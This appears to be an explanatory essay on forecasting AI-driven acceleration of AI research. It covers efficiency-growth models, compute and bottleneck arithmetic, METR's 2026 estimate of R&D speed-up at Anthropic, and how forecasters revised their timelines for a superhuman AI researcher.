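Progress speeds up without any new chips if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *r* is above 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.4 and efficiency first doubles in six months. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the one before, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in just under three years. If *λ* is instead 0.4 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and the same gain takes seven years.

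This approach avoids measuring intelligence. Engineers can choose a job, count the operations needed to do it before and after a change, and divide one number by the other. Operations have a true zero, so "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning. Ord adds that the model gives something like a lower bound, because an AI system could also use its research to become more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that helped more than improving efficiency.

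Ord is more critical of the equation's form. When efficiency, *A*, appears as a simple power, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity by some date. But if the rate of improvement were proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth would stay faster than exponential but never reach infinity. A forecast of infinity may therefore come from the forecaster's choice of equation.

Critics still see the starting assumption that AI can do a researcher's whole job as the weak point. Forecasters can use an efficiency model to estimate what might happen if AI reaches that level, but not whether it ever will.

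### Chips for experiments

Millions of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) asked whether this would hold them back, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers. In the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, the two are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

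The choice depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. If they can't, each useful experiment needs more computing power as models grow. The methods that improved AI most between 2017 and 2023 seem to have helped large models more than small ones, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

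Better research taste could save some of these experiments, but only up to a point. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to pick good hypotheses, which is close to research taste, and assumes that every test takes the same time no matter who picked it. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. A researcher who finds a good one by insight 10% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds on 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% of tries. A researcher with perfect taste succeeds every time, which is about five times as fast. That advantage can't exceed ten times, however rare good hypotheses become, because the first researcher still finds one by insight on 10% of tries.

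In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect judge needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in biology, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. AI research is closer to the fast case, except that the largest training runs take months. Luuk's ceiling also depends on intelligence affecting only the choice of test, but a good scientist may also invent a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once.

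### When one ability holds up the rest

The same kind of limit applies if AI lacks one of the abilities that research needs. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, 10 days of decisions that AI couldn't make limited the speed-up to a factor of ten. If AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster instead of instantly, the project takes 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 days, so the project runs about nine times faster.

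| Share of research AI can't speed up | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A forecaster who measures only what AI can do will see progress from left to right across this table. The share in the first column, which nobody measures, matters more once AI is fast.

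That share will probably change. It could shrink because AI gets better at the missing work, or because people find ways to need less of it. A scientist who can run only one experiment a month chooses it carefully, but if experiments become nearly free, it may be quicker to run all of them than to choose among them. The company could also move all its staff to the remaining 10% once AI does the other 90%, which helps if the work divides easily among people.

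The share could also grow. When AI generates thousands of plausible theories, as Tao says it now can, deciding which of them deserve attention takes more judgement than before. Large experiments on scarce chips will also still have to be chosen carefully, however cheap small ones become. The calculation is therefore a good way to see how much one missing ability could matter, but it can't establish a permanent limit on speed. Critics who expect such a limit have to show that the work requiring that ability will stay hard to automate and hard to work around.

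### How much has AI sped up research?

Forecasters can now check some of these ideas against evidence from inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

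The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, progress on this estimate was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

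Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is far higher than the index's figure. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence and pointed out that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. If AI made about 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 55% at its old pace, the overall speed-up would be about 1.7 times. This is a rough illustration, since progress also depends on chips, but it shows that both figures could be true.

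Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day by mid-2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Anthropic had earlier suggested a fourfold gain. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI made each hour of every employee's time, including time in meetings, as productive as four hours without it. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely.

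Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the most important caveat, METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Companies train AI on such tasks, so progress on the index could have sped up without research taste improving any faster. Some evidence suggests that the gains are broader. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But even when a coding task is vaguely worded, someone has already decided that it is worth doing. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

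### Timelines after the METR report

The report surprised forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 was less than 4%.

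Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think that it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

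| What they extended or modelled | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | During 2027 |
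| The full model, made to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These results agree closely but aren't independent. Most of them depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's reports about itself, or both, so an error in either would move several dates together. None of them uses a direct test of research taste. Forcing a model to match a result that was very unlikely under the model is also risky, because the mismatch may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason for the mismatch but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

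Their forecasts have changed considerably within a year. The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising forecasts as evidence comes in is reasonable, but changes this large suggest that the dates are much less certain than they look.

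Others agree with the direction of the change but favour a smaller one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI progressed in mathematics in 2026. That progress is good evidence that a field can change quickly once AI reaches a certain level, but AI research may not follow the same course, because its results take longer to check.

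The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has previously argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as thought, so automating the thought alone won't produce an explosion, and that AI still lacks many abilities that ordinary jobs require. Erdil's date is later than the others partly because automating all work is a much bigger task than automating AI research. But 20% is also well below what the AI Futures Project would give for a similar event, so they also disagree about how likely an explosion is.

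### Have the forecasts been too high or too low?

If measures such as benchmarks leave out abilities that AI lacks, forecasts based on them should overestimate real-world results, even when scores rise as predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that they were mostly too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

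Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

AI 2027 was an exception, because it had predicted faster progress than almost any other forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate the two forecasters later raised to 75%. The scenario was least accurate about AI's uplift, the quantity most closely tied to an intelligence explosion. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, their group estimated that uplift was only 17% of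 what the scenario had predicted for that point.

That looked like the error critics would expect, with benchmarks rising while real research hardly sped up. But if METR's estimate is right, the speed-up had moved five months ahead of the scenario by late 2026. The missing ability may have arrived late, or the speed-up may be hard to notice until AI can do a large share of the work. The bottleneck arithmetic would suggest the second explanation, because if AI makes half the work ten times faster, the whole runs only 1.8 times faster.

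Leaving out an ability that AI lacks doesn't make its progress look slower, so omitted abilities can't explain the forecasts that were too low. Some of those errors came from measurable quantities that people had measured badly. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's biological anchors. The review found that her assumptions about budgets and chip prices were nearly correct. Her main mistake was to assume that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of progress on a single image-recognition task.

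Omitted abilities better explain a different kind of failed forecast. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but is puzzled that the expected growth and job losses haven't followed. AI may lack abilities that most jobs need and tests don't cover, such as remembering what a colleague said last month. But laws, habits and the time it takes to reorganise a company would also delay these effects, even if AI could do everything.

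In Todd's comparison, revenue is the best evidence about abilities that nobody tests, because customers pay for useful work rather than benchmark scores. Its rapid growth counts against the view that AI has improved only on tests. But customers mostly buy help with tasks they have already chosen, so even $100 billion of revenue is weak evidence about AI's research taste.
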